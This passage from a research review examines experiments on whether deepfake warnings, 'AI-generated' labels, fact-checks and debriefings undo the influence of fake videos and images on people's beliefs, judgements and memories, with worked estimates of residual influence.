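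*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which 997 people read news that carried either an AI byline from the start or a late disclosure of concealed AI use. The bylines had no significant effect on credibility, but the late disclosure lowered the credibility of both the content and its source.

So a late notice doesn't necessarily have a weaker effect than an early one, and it may have a stronger one when it exposes concealment. Whether this is good depends on the content. If readers come to distrust a health agency because of accurate posts, they lose a useful source of information. Followers of an account that passed off a synthetic picture as news have good reason to trust it less, but their distrust may do little to reduce the picture's influence if they no longer remember which account showed it to them.

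### What nobody seems to have tested yet

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the Picture-O-Meter experiment and no experiment that varies when people see an "AI-generated" label on an AI-generated image. Höltervennhoff et al., Pawelczyk et al. and Weikmann et al. varied the label's accuracy, type or source instead. Weikmann et al. describe fact-checks and community notes as measures that platforms take after false content has spread, but in their experiment the notices were already on the post when participants first saw it.

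A better test would add a baseline group that sees only the caption. The other groups would see the image with no label, with a label shown at the same time, or with a label shown later. Participants in every group would then say whether the event happened and answer questions about the people or institutions involved.

Ruffin, Wang and Levchenko (2023), in *Explaining Why Fake Photos are Fake*, got a baseline another way. They tracked down the originals of manipulated photographs of politicians and other public figures that had circulated online. Their 543 participants saw either the originals, the manipulated versions, or the manipulated versions with an explanation of the changes. People who saw the originals could answer the same questions about the same person without having seen the fake.

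The explanation appeared alongside the picture, so the study did not test explanations given later, but its results show why asking participants only one question is not enough. For some pictures, the explanation made people agree less with the message that the fake was meant to convey, but it also made their feelings towards the person in the picture more negative. Originals cannot serve as a baseline for images generated entirely by software, because no original exists.

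Such an experiment would need about 1,700 people in each group to establish that late and concurrent labels differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations, assuming there is no true difference. Even then, researchers could measure residual influence only roughly. If the picture raised belief in the event by 0.3 standard deviations and the label removed all of it, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Using more persuasive pictures or showing each participant several would narrow that range. Researchers would also need to survey participants again some weeks later, because labels are generally easiest to remember just after people read them.

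## Flagged deepfake videos and judgements of the people in them

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show people saying or doing things they did not. Two recent sets of deepfake experiments include a comparison group that never encountered the false claim, which most experiments on labelled images lack. Estimates based on their results put the share of a flagged video's influence that survives the warning at between about a third and nearly four-fifths. In both sets, however, the warning came before the video. Fact-checks and debriefings given afterwards are closer to a label added after exposure, but studies of them have produced conflicting results.

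### A filmed confession

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a one-minute video in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, seems to admit to taking a bribe while a hidden camera films him in a bar. The researchers made the deepfake by filming one actor and swapping in another actor's face. The control group saw a video of a man talking in the same bar, but the researchers had covered the incriminating words with the noise of a slot machine.

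Before watching the deepfake, warned participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake" and that deepfakes show people doing or saying things they did not. This warning goes further than a bare provenance label because it tells viewers that Carter never made the confession, but it leaves open whether he took a bribe. Afterwards, participants rated whether he was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle.

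The first experiment had only two groups. The average rating was −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 in the group that saw the flagged deepfake. The flagged video also lowered ratings of Carter's suitability for a public position by 1.32 points. Because no group saw the deepfake without a warning, the experiment could not measure how much the warning helped.

The second experiment added that group, the real video, and a general warning that only told people that deepfake videos exist. The last column of the table gives the share of each video's effect that remained after a warning.

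| Video and warning | Guilt | Belief that the video was a deepfake | Residual influence on guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, confession inaudible | −0.29 | 0.00 | (baseline) |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | −0.18 | 0.72 |
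| Real video, specific warning | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

For the deepfake with the specific warning, the calculation is

(0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 0.37

The warning left about 37% of the video's influence. This estimate comes from three groups of only 34 to 48 people each, and its 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistics, is about 10% to 64%. The experiment is good evidence that some influence survived, but it does not measure the amount precisely.

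Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, which allows a second estimate of residual influence. In the control group, 10.4% judged Carter guilty and cited something in the video as a reason. The figure was 86.5% among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 47.1% among those who got the specific warning. By this count, residual influence is 0.48.

The general warning did not make people any more likely to think the video was a deepfake, yet it lowered their guilt ratings almost as much as the specific warning did. Compared with the general warning, the specific one changed people's beliefs about the video's origin by 1.7 points and their beliefs about Carter by 0.11. The groups were too small to rule out a larger benefit from the specific warning, but this result would be odd if people were inferring Carter's guilt from the video's origin.

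The general warning also weakened the effect of the real confession, which is why Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. A specific warning mistakenly attached to the real video removed about a third of its influence. A guilty official could exploit this by calling a genuine recording a deepfake.

For the third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky used generative AI to make a two-minute video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. British participants who got the specific warning rated her guilt at 1.04, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the video without a warning. The experiment had no control video, so they compared the ratings with zero. But the control groups in the first two experiments had scored below zero, so zero is not a safe substitute for a baseline. The pattern of ratings was similar to that in the earlier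 experiments, even though the kind of person, offence and technology were different.

### Viewers who accepted that the video was fake

Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who had seen a deepfake with a warning and said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake, so as to exclude those who disbelieved the warning.

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers thought the video was fake. Of these, 28 (53.8%) still relied on it to judge Carter guilty, and the 52 viewers' average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for the whole warned group. In the second experiment, 21 of the 47 viewers who thought the video was fake after either warning (44.7%) still relied on it in this way, as did 15 of 30 in the third. Among people who had heard no confession, only 10% to 12% called Carter guilty because of the video.

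The 47 viewers in the second experiment rated guilt at 0.43 on average, which gives a residual influence of 0.30. This is not far below the 0.37 for everyone who received the specific warning, so distrust of the warning explains little of the remaining influence.

The researchers' method of identifying these viewers has a weakness, because it pools "maybe yes" answers with "probably yes" and "definitely yes". Someone who thinks a video may be fake also thinks it may be real, and can reasonably give it some weight when judging the person in it. A stricter test would include only people who were certain.

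Most of these viewers did not say that the warning had persuaded them. Asked why they thought the video was a deepfake, 61.5% of those in the first experiment mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and 42.3% mentioned the warning. In the third experiment, the figures were 80% and 20%. The warning seems to have prompted people to look for flaws, and they then relied on what they saw. If so, warnings would protect people less well against better deepfakes, which have fewer flaws to find.

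The researchers' attention check may also have raised the figures a little. To stay in the first two experiments, people who saw a confession had to know where Carter said he had hidden the money, which he revealed in the last few seconds of the video. The check excluded 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second. It would have excluded anyone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake, although on a real platform the warning would have worked for that person.

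### Judging a man who does not exist

The question itself raises a more serious doubt, because John Carter is a fictional man in a fictional deepfake and participants knew almost nothing about him apart from the video. Clark and Lewandowsky call this a "nested fiction" and concede that it may have made it unclear whether the video counted as evidence. They cannot rule out that part of the video's influence came from participants losing track of what was supposed to be real in the scenario.

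To defend the method, they point out that few film viewers decide a character is innocent of his on-screen crimes because the film is fiction. Viewers can judge fictional people much as they judge real ones. But this comparison also supports the objection. A cinema audience ignores the staging because it has no bearing on what happens in the story. If participants treated Carter's video that way, a warning that the footage was fake would have seemed irrelevant to them, and their ratings would reflect what happens in the story rather than what they would believe about a real official.

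Unwarned viewers' ratings give this objection some support. On average, they found it close to impossible to say whether the video was a deepfake (0.27), yet they rated Carter's guilt at 2.14 out of a possible 3. People that unsure about a recording of a real official would probably be more hesitant to call him guilty. Alternatively, they may have had no doubts until the researchers asked about deepfakes.

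However, Clark and Lewandowsky read participants' explanations and found nobody who seemed confused about the layers of fiction. People discussed the evidence and its credibility within the scenario. The warnings also lowered guilt ratings by about a point and a half, which would not have happened if everyone had treated the video as a film. Most likely, some participants judged the story and others judged the evidence. If so, 37% overstates the influence that a flagged deepfake of a real official would have, though it is hard to say by how much.

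### A false witness

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, tested a fake accusation instead of a fake confession. Each of the two experiments had 1,250 UK participants, so their estimates are much more precise than those from the earlier experiments.

All participants read a 399-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had badly injured a woman. It included a public statement by a fictional local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the dangerous road and said the culprit would be caught. The control group read only the briefing. The others then watched a deepfake of just under a minute in which a woman on a podcast says she saw the crash and recognised Whittaker as the driver. Whittaker never appears in the video, so viewers did not see him do or admit anything.

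The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. It stated that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore likely to be false, so it was both a provenance label and a veracity label. In both experiments, the warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt, but they remained well above the control group's.

The researchers wanted to know whether the warning would work better if people also had reason to doubt the witness, as Spearing's earlier work with ChatGPT's article on taxes had suggested it might. In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier studies had found that listeners tend to find speakers with foreign accents less credible. But the Indian-accented witness raised guilt ratings slightly more than the British-accented one, and the warning worked about equally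 well for both.

Among unwarned viewers, those who thought the British-accented video was fake tended to give lower guilt ratings (a correlation of −0.24). The link was weaker for the Indian-accented version (−0.10) and could be due to chance. Spearing and colleagues suspect that UK listeners can hear the flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction reduced the video's influence, but it also weakened the warning. Based on the published statistics, the warning's effect was about 0.73 standard deviations after the favourable introduction and 0.27 after the unflattering one.

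Working back from the same statistics gives rough values for residual influence. In the first experiment, the warning left about 60% of the video's effect. In the second, it left about two-thirds when the witness was a doctor and nearly four-fifths when she was a fraudster, though the difference could be due to chance. The video had a larger effect when the witness was credible, so the warning had more to remove. The fraudster's video with a warning still had roughly half the effect of the doctor's video without one, and people who saw it rated Whittaker's guilt about one standard deviation higher than the control group did.

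The voiceover also shows whether warned viewers had stopped using the video as testimony. If the recording is fake, the woman in it never made the accusation, so whether she is a doctor or a fraudster should not affect judgements of guilt. Yet among warned viewers, the flattering introduction still raised guilt ratings by about 0.45 standard deviations. Many of them must have continued to give weight to her accusation, either because they doubted the warning or because they believed it but failed to apply it.

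Some of the remaining suspicion may have been reasonable, because the warning said the content was "likely" to be false, not certainly so. People who had read only the briefing had no particular reason to suspect a politician who complained about a road. A warned viewer who chose "impossible to say" on the scale might therefore count as influenced by the video, although the researchers regard that answer as the proper one when the evidence is too weak.

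In the first experiment, participants summarised the incident in their own words, and a summary that mentioned the accusation but expressed doubt about it received half marks for blaming Whittaker. This scoring inflated the measure of blame, because it counted careful viewers who reported the accusation as unconfirmed as partly blaming him. The second experiment dropped the written summaries and found the same pattern, so the scoring cannot explain the result.

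Spearing and colleagues find the size of the remaining influence somewhat surprising, because corrections of false accusations in text often restore people's impressions of the accused. They attribute it to the gap in the mental model. A hit-and-run needs a driver, and viewers who discard the accusation against Whittaker are left without one. This fits the text experiments, in which corrections worked much better when they named another cause. Telling some warned viewers who had really been driving would have tested this explanation, but no group received that information.

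The gap left by discarding false information cannot fully explain its continued influence. Carter's confession did not account for any puzzling event, so viewers who discarded it had nothing left to explain, yet about a third of its influence remained.

### What a warning given first can show about late labels

Neither set of experiments tests a late label, because everyone who received a warning read it before the video began. Research on headlines does not support the inference that if an advance warning leaves a third or more of the influence, a later one must leave at least as much. Neither Brashier and colleagues nor Grady and colleagues found that early notices had a lasting advantage over late ones.

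The timing of the warning narrows down the possible causes. The model-updating account attributes the remaining influence to an understanding that people formed before the correction, but these viewers read the warning before they heard the confession or accusation. They also answered the questions within a few minutes, so they had little time to forget the warning. The videos can therefore remain influential without a delayed warning or a lapse of memory. If the same thing happens with still images, labelling them sooner would not solve the problem.

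Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency is not enough and that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting harmful deepfakes. Their results support the first conclusion, with the reservation about fictional cases. Removing a video would help only people who have not yet seen it. For those who have, the only remedy left is some kind of late notice.

### Fact-checks after the video

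*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, 2026) reports a test of a notice given after people had watched deepfake videos of real politicians. The study surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021, according to *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026).

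The American video made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat in Congress, seem to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to deliver a tirade against immigrants. Other participants watched genuine speeches. Some people read general advice on spotting false news before they watched, and others read a fact-check immediately afterwards.

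Viewers in both countries found the fabricated videos far less believable than the genuine ones, presumably because the statements were so out of character, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, while people who already disliked them had little room to rate them lower. The Pelosi video did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot.

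The fact-checks lowered belief in the videos further but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The general advice had almost no effect. The higher-order inference account predicts this pattern. But the negative feelings had largely faded in both countries by the end of the week.

That fading is hard to reconcile with the retrieval account, which predicts more influence as time passes. The account could still be right about belief in a specific event, but how much people like a famous politician also depends on years of other impressions.

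Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that a journalistic fact-check was a much more effective correction. The experiment had 2,085 participants and used fake videos suggesting that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos worsened people's attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for him or her. Crudely edited videos did as much damage as AI-generated ones, whereas text-only fakes did no substantial damage. The fact-check greatly reduced the harm and in some cases eliminated it.

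The third piece of evidence on late notices comes from *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools that anyone can find online, and showed the results to 443 people in Ireland. Hedrih (2025) explains in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* that each participant saw two true stories and, between them, one invented scandal about either Simon Harris, now the deputy prime minister, or the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald.

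According to Hedrih, 6% of participants said they remembered the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an audio or video deepfake, and 25% after a deepfake made with a paid service. Willingness to vote for the politician fell by up to 20% in some conditions, but willingness to vote for McDonald did not fall. Murphy and colleagues did not find the deepfakes consistently more effective than plain text.

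The researchers then told participants which story was fabricated, and invited some of them back a week later. The 300 people in the follow-up saw both fabricated stories, one of which was new to them. This let the researchers compare people who had seen a given fake the week before with people who had not, which is close to a no-exposure baseline. Murphy and colleagues found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories. Between 86% and 92% of people could pick out the fake.

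This is encouraging, but the debriefing may not be the only cause. Everyone was debriefed, as research ethics requires, so we don't know what people would have believed after a week without it. The harm to Pelosi and Buma had mostly disappeared within a similar period, even though the fact-checks had not repaired it. For one of the two politicians, the video also had no original effect on voting, which left little for a follow-up of 300 people to detect.

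### Why some reputations recovered and others did not

One possible explanation is that the fact-checks corrected different things. According to Petrova, those in the American and Dutch study refuted the statements in the videos point by point. That can fail to repair the reputation of a politician shown in a deepfake. Somebody who learns that a claim about immigrants is false, but half believes that Buma made it, has no reason to think better of him. They would need to know that he never said it. Participants did believe the videos less afterwards, so they must have taken in some of that message, but it may have been a small part of what they read. In a debriefing, researchers first tell participants that they invented the story. Dan's fact-check may have been closer to a debriefing, since it concerned a politician who was innocent of the scandal.

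The videos may also have done their damage in different ways. Most viewers of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes were already sceptical before the fact-check. If a video lowers opinions without convincing people, a correction that works by making it less convincing has no belief to remove. The harm might come simply from seeing Pelosi's face alongside words praising a riot. *Beyond Credibility* similarly distinguishes whether people find a misleading image credible from whether it changes what they believe. A corruption scandal is easier to believe of a politician than a complete reversal of her views. Viewers who believed Dan's videos would have had a belief to give up, and giving it up could have restored their opinion of the politician.

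Results also depend on what people are asked. *Would I lie to you?*, a study of political misinformation, notes that corrected falsehoods often influence people's inferences more than their stated beliefs. That would explain why belief fell in the American and Dutch study but reputations did not change. It does not explain Dan's results, in which attitudes, emotions and voting intentions all improved, so corrections can evidently affect judgements about a person too.

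Of these explanations, the content of the correction seems the most promising, partly because it agrees with the experiments on text and partly because fact-checkers can change that content. For a deepfake, they could add to the words "AI-generated" that the person never said what the video shows. However, none of these studies compared notices with different content after the same video, so the explanation remains a guess.

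Research on deepfakes as a whole does little to settle the question. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for studies published up to April 2024 on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memory and behaviour. They found 22 studies, many of which used poor methods and did not compare deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. The results on whether deepfakes are unusually persuasive were often inconclusive. The experiments they describe typically measured effects straight after participants watched the video.

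The same limit applies to the warned viewers of Carter and Whittaker, since neither team questioned them again. The 37% figure applies only to the first few minutes. If opinions of a fictional official recover as opinions of Pelosi did, much of it might be gone within a week. It might also last longer, because people know nothing else about John Carter. In the American and Dutch study, opinions recovered while the researchers were not showing participants the videos. Americans who saw the Pelosi video a second time during the study thought even less of her, although they found its claims no more believable than before.

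## Whether images are remembered and believed differently from text

Findings about corrected text are a good guide to labelled images only if people believe and remember the two in similar ways. The results of the deepfake experiments conflict. Dan found that fake videos damaged politicians far more than text-only fakes did, while Murphy and colleagues found no consistent difference. Most experiments that present the same false claim in several formats have found that people believe the versions about equally. Pictures can leave strong memories, but estimates of how well people remember a picture's label range from very poor to very good.

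### One false claim as text, image and video

In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared false news stories presented as text, with an AI-generated still image, or with genuine video taken out of context. The participants, 982 American adults, read mock news articles about two false stories. One claimed that a missile had struck flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had reached a peace deal.

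The format of the airliner story made no difference to how credible people found it, how they felt about it or whether they would engage with it. People found the peace deal story more credible with misattributed video than as text. The AI image rarely did better than text or video. Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that video has an advantage when an issue is prominent and polarised and plausible real footage exists, but they could not separate these explanations with only two stories.

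Some participants also received a fact-check, which lowered credibility for both stories by about the same amount in every format. This is the most direct evidence on whether false images are harder to correct than false text, but it is imprecise. Each of the nine groups had about 109 people, if the groups were equal, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between formats of a third of a standard deviation. That is larger than the whole effect of an "AI-generated" label in the experiments that showed labels with images. The control groups rated the credibility of authentic content, so they do not provide a no-exposure baseline. The data also date from December 2023, and image generators have improved since.

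Two other experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, tested cheapfakes, which mislead through simple editing or a false context instead of AI. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports that edited videos were no more credible than text or images alone. Disinformation could lower support for the politician it attacked, especially when other users seemed to endorse it, but richer formats such as video did not lower support further.

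Most of these comparisons rely on credibility ratings, which may miss part of a picture's influence. *Beyond Credibility* reports an experiment with 802 people in which the same false message from the same politician appeared in a deepfake, a cheapfake and a video with a false context. Viewers gave the deepfake and the cheapfake low credibility ratings but still formed a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician. Two formats could therefore seem equally credible and still differ in how they affect viewers' beliefs and attitudes.

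Experiments may also understate the effect of pictures by making people examine them. In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, participants rated each picture's realism before they judged the headline. A separate group of 150 people who did not rate the pictures believed the false headlines slightly more (4.41 compared with 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 10). Both groups believed the true headlines almost equally. The difference for false headlines is small and only just statistically significant, but people scrolling through a feed behave more like the group that did not rate the pictures.

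### Pictures and false memories

People are very good at remembering pictures. *Pictures Are Not Always Worth a Thousand Words* (Whitehead, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic experiment in which people studied 2,500 pairs of pictures. Three days later, when shown one picture from a pair, they picked its partner from two options more than 90% of the time. Dual coding theory would predict strong memory for pictures, but not what happens when a picture is false.

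Research on this question began with photographs psychologists had doctored by hand. Whitehead and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Wade and colleagues, in which doctored photographs made people more likely to believe they had flown in a hot-air balloon as children. In a 2007 study by Sacchi and colleagues, a doctored photograph of the lone protester facing tanks near Tiananmen Square led people to believe large crowds had been there.

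*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which half the participants developed a complete or partial false memory after seeing a fake childhood photograph. In the original "Lost in the Mall" study, 25% of participants came to remember being lost in a shopping centre as a child, as did 35% in a recent replication. The participants who saw the fake photograph also did guided imagery exercises over three interviews, which could have produced false memories without any picture, so the comparison doesn't show that photographs are more likely than words to create false memories.

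Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how images edited with AI affect memory. Their 200 participants looked through 24 original pictures for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same pictures, versions in which AI had altered 12 of the 24, or five-second AI videos made from either the original or the altered pictures. The alterations included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression. Participants then answered questions about the originals, such as whether they remembered the bride smiling.

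| Second set | False memories, out of 12 | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Original images again (control) | 2.27 | 1 |
| AI videos of the original images | 2.84 | 1.25 times |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 | 1.67 times |
| AI videos of the edited images | 4.64 | 2.05 times |

The edited images clearly led to more false answers than the originals did. The additional effect of turning them into videos is less certain, because a simple t-test on the published averages gives p ≈ .04 before adjusting for multiple comparisons.

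Part of the gap may exist because the control group saw the correct version twice, which should have strengthened their memory of it. No group saw the originals just once, with no second set afterwards. People who missed a detail the first time may also have answered from the more recent version. Either process could contribute to the gap without a false picture overwriting an accurate memory.

Every group saw the second set with the label "AI-enhanced image", so the edits led to false memories despite the label. But the label did not identify what had changed, and participants expected to give feedback on a photo filter. Because no group saw the second set without the label, the experiment cannot show whether the label helped. It also measured memory of pictures that participants had really seen, whereas someone who sees a fully synthetic picture of a robbery has no original to remember.

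### Seeing a picture again

People tend to judge a statement as more true if they have encountered it before. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, puts this repetition effect at about half a standard deviation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes it as robust in people aged 5 to 80 and for trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

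Repetition also affects how credible images seem. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people genuine and AI-generated images, then mixed some of them with new ones and asked how credible each was. Participants rated the repeated images as more credible whether or not AI had made them, and the effect varied little from image to image. Grinfeld and colleagues leave open whether the same mental process causes the effect for images and for statements.

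According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, the effect was stronger among participants who generally gave images low ratings. The university suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Or their ratings may simply have had more room to rise.

NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a much larger study, in which a team led by Saifuddin Ahmed showed 8,070 people in eight countries viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. People who had already seen a deepfake online believed its claim more than those who had not. The difference was larger among people who relied mainly on social media for news, and higher cognitive ability did not protect against the effect.

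Ahmed's team did not decide who had seen the videos beforehand, so repetition may not be the cause. People who spend more time on social media might both encounter more deepfakes and believe more of what they see there. Some participants may also have wrongly remembered seeing a video because its claim sounded familiar. In their experiment, Grinfeld and colleagues avoided these problems by controlling which images participants saw twice.

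Repetition could make a late label less effective. Someone who saw the Paris picture in three posts before reading a fact-check may have found it more convincing each time. A fact-check that reprints the picture adds another exposure, though experiments with headlines suggest that repeating a falsehood to correct it does more good than harm. It is more worrying if the picture reappears without its label after the correction. Neither Grinfeld and colleagues nor Ahmed's team gave participants a correction, so their results cannot show whether repetition revives a belief that a label has reduced.

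### Memory for the label

A label can protect someone who sees the picture again only if she remembers the label or the platform shows it again. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, the 2,870 participants read a news article about protests in California and then answered a yes-or-no question about whether its image was AI-generated.

| Picture with the article | Share who said it was AI-generated |
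|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% |

The label stated that the image was AI-generated and named the tool, OpenAI's DALL·E, yet only about half of the people who saw it said afterwards that AI had made the picture. Many of them were probably guessing. Suppose that everyone who remembered the label answered correctly and everyone else answered like the unlabelled group. Then the share who remembered it would be

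(51.6 − 45.8) / (100 − 45.8) ≈ 0.11

or about one person in nine. If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 20%. People spent over 90 seconds on the article page on average, so they had time to see the label, but the experiment cannot distinguish those who forgot it from those who never noticed it.

People's beliefs about the picture's origin mattered more than what they had seen. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to request the publication's newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. Average demand for the newsletter hardly differed between the four groups, ranging from 36.5% to 39.3%.

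Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but participants gave their opinion of the picture only after deciding about the newsletter. Someone who already disliked the publication might have turned down the newsletter and then assumed the picture was AI-generated. To address this, the researchers used the randomly assigned label to estimate the effect of believing a picture was AI-generated. The estimate supported an effect on the publication's perceived quality, but was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected decisions about the newsletter.

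Memory was also poor in *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), in which 110 people classified 40 videos as real or fake. The screen showed the correct answer immediately after each judgement, which amounts to a provenance label shown just after exposure. Participants then judged the same 40 videos in a new order. They also completed this procedure with 40 videos from a second collection.

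Anyone who remembered every answer would have scored 100% in the second round, but average accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 68.0% for the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% for the second. When people had misjudged a video and had seen on screen that they were wrong, they made the same mistake again 56% of the time in the first collection and 49% in the second. When they had been right, they switched to the wrong answer 18% of the time in the first collection and 20% in the second.

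People improved mostly by recognising more of the fakes, while the share of real videos they called fake did not change. "Fake" may therefore be easier to remember than "real", which would suit platforms that label only synthetic content.

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested people's memory of real and fake clips of Joe Biden speaking. The 204 participants watched about 50 short clips, each with a label stating whether Biden's words were real or fake. Later in the same session, they correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

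The same correction for guessing makes the results easier to compare.

| Experiment | Correct without the label | Correct after the label | Implied share of labels remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adena and colleagues, AI image | 45.8% | 51.6% | 11% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, first collection | 63.3% | 68.0% | 13% |
| Hashmi and colleagues, second collection | 59.5% | 68.2% | 21% |
| *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality* | 50% (assumed) | 89.0% | 78% |

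The Biden figure averages the two success rates and assumes that people would have guessed at random without labels. They would probably have done better than that, since many of the fake statements sounded implausible. If they could have classified 70% of the clips correctly without labels, they would have remembered about 63% of the labels, which is still several times the share in the other experiments.

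### Why the memory tests disagree

The label was much more prominent in the Biden study than in Adena and colleagues' study. In the Biden study, every clip had a label and the exercise was about telling real from fake. Adena and colleagues' participants read the article for its text, and nobody told them that the label under the picture would matter. Most people who see a label on social media are in a similar position.

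Hashmi and colleagues' participants saw a verdict after every video, so prominence cannot explain why they did so badly. They may have had trouble telling the videos apart. One collection consisted of frontal shots of faces, and someone who cannot tell which face she saw earlier cannot recall the verdict that went with it. A Biden clip contains a particular statement that viewers can remember and associate with the label. The picture of the couple at the Place de la République is closer to a Biden clip in this respect.

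The questions differed too. The Biden study tested whether people could recall a video's status, whereas Hashmi and colleagues asked people to judge each video again, and some may have relied on how the video looked rather than on their memory of the feedback. Adena and colleagues did not offer "unsure" as an answer, so people who had paid no attention to the picture's origin had to guess.

The difference can't be confidently attributed to timing. The Biden labels accompanied the clips, while Hashmi and colleagues' feedback followed the videos, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways. Also, tags shown after headlines produced better results a week later than tags shown with them.

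Motivation may also affect memory. Republicans and people with a lower opinion of Biden were better at telling his real statements from the fake ones. The researchers explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of when people think carefully about a message. If the fake statements made Biden look bad, the discomfort account would predict the opposite, since his critics would have more reason to resist the labels. But people can remember that a clip is fake and still hold it against the speaker, as many viewers did when judging the fictional official John Carter.

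None of these experiments tested whether people remember an image's provenance label after several days. Guo and colleagues' participants remembered verdicts on headlines fairly well after a week, but those verdicts concerned the claims, not the origin of an image. In *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*, Grubbs (2025) used three experiments to examine how "AI-generated" labels on pictures affect whether people believe and remember the accompanying statements. However, a person could easily remember a statement and forget the picture's label.

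### Pictures inside corrections

If pictures are memorable, adding one to a correction might help people remember the correction. Whitehead and colleagues tested this in six experiments at Duke University, using common misconceptions about science. One correction was that encephalitis is an inflammation of the brain, not the liver. It appeared as text alone or with a simple picture of a liver or a brain. Some liver pictures had a red X, and some brain pictures had a green tick.

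A picture can make a claim seem truer even when it provides no evidence. Psychologists call this the truthiness effect. For example, people are more inclined to believe that turtles are deaf when they see a picture of a turtle beside the claim. A picture of a liver might therefore have reinforced the mistake.

The pictures neither helped nor harmed the corrections. In the first experiment, belief in the misconceptions fell by 2.55 points on a seven-point scale after text alone, 2.56 with a picture of the misconception and 2.52 when the picture also had a red X. The pattern was the same after two weeks, with falls of 1.85, 1.71 and 1.93 points, compared with 0.49 for uncorrected misconceptions. The final experiment, with 640 people, tested belief in the correct facts instead, and pictures again had no benefit.

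These results are somewhat reassuring for fact-checkers who reprint a fake image with a cross over it, but the comparison is loose. A fake photograph of a robbery looks like evidence that the robbery happened, while a drawing of a liver doesn't look like evidence for any claim about encephalitis. Whitehead and colleagues' corrections also gave the right answer in text, so the red X added nothing to what people had just read, whereas an "AI-generated" stamp across an image may be the only correction a viewer gets.

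### What can be concluded about images and text

Three of the studies that seem to show that images have a special power included no correction: Grinfeld and colleagues' experiment on repetition, Ahmed's survey of viral deepfakes, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment on false memories. They show, with varying certainty, how images affect people who have not received a correction, so they cannot measure continued influence.

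The studies that did include labels or corrections cannot measure it either. Adena and colleagues used a true article, so there was no false claim whose influence could persist. The Biden study and Hashmi and colleagues tested whether people could identify fakes, which concerns beliefs about origin. Whitehead and colleagues put pictures in the corrections instead of the misinformation. Only Hameleers and van der Meer corrected the same false claim in text and image form, but they had no group to show what people would have believed without seeing the claim.

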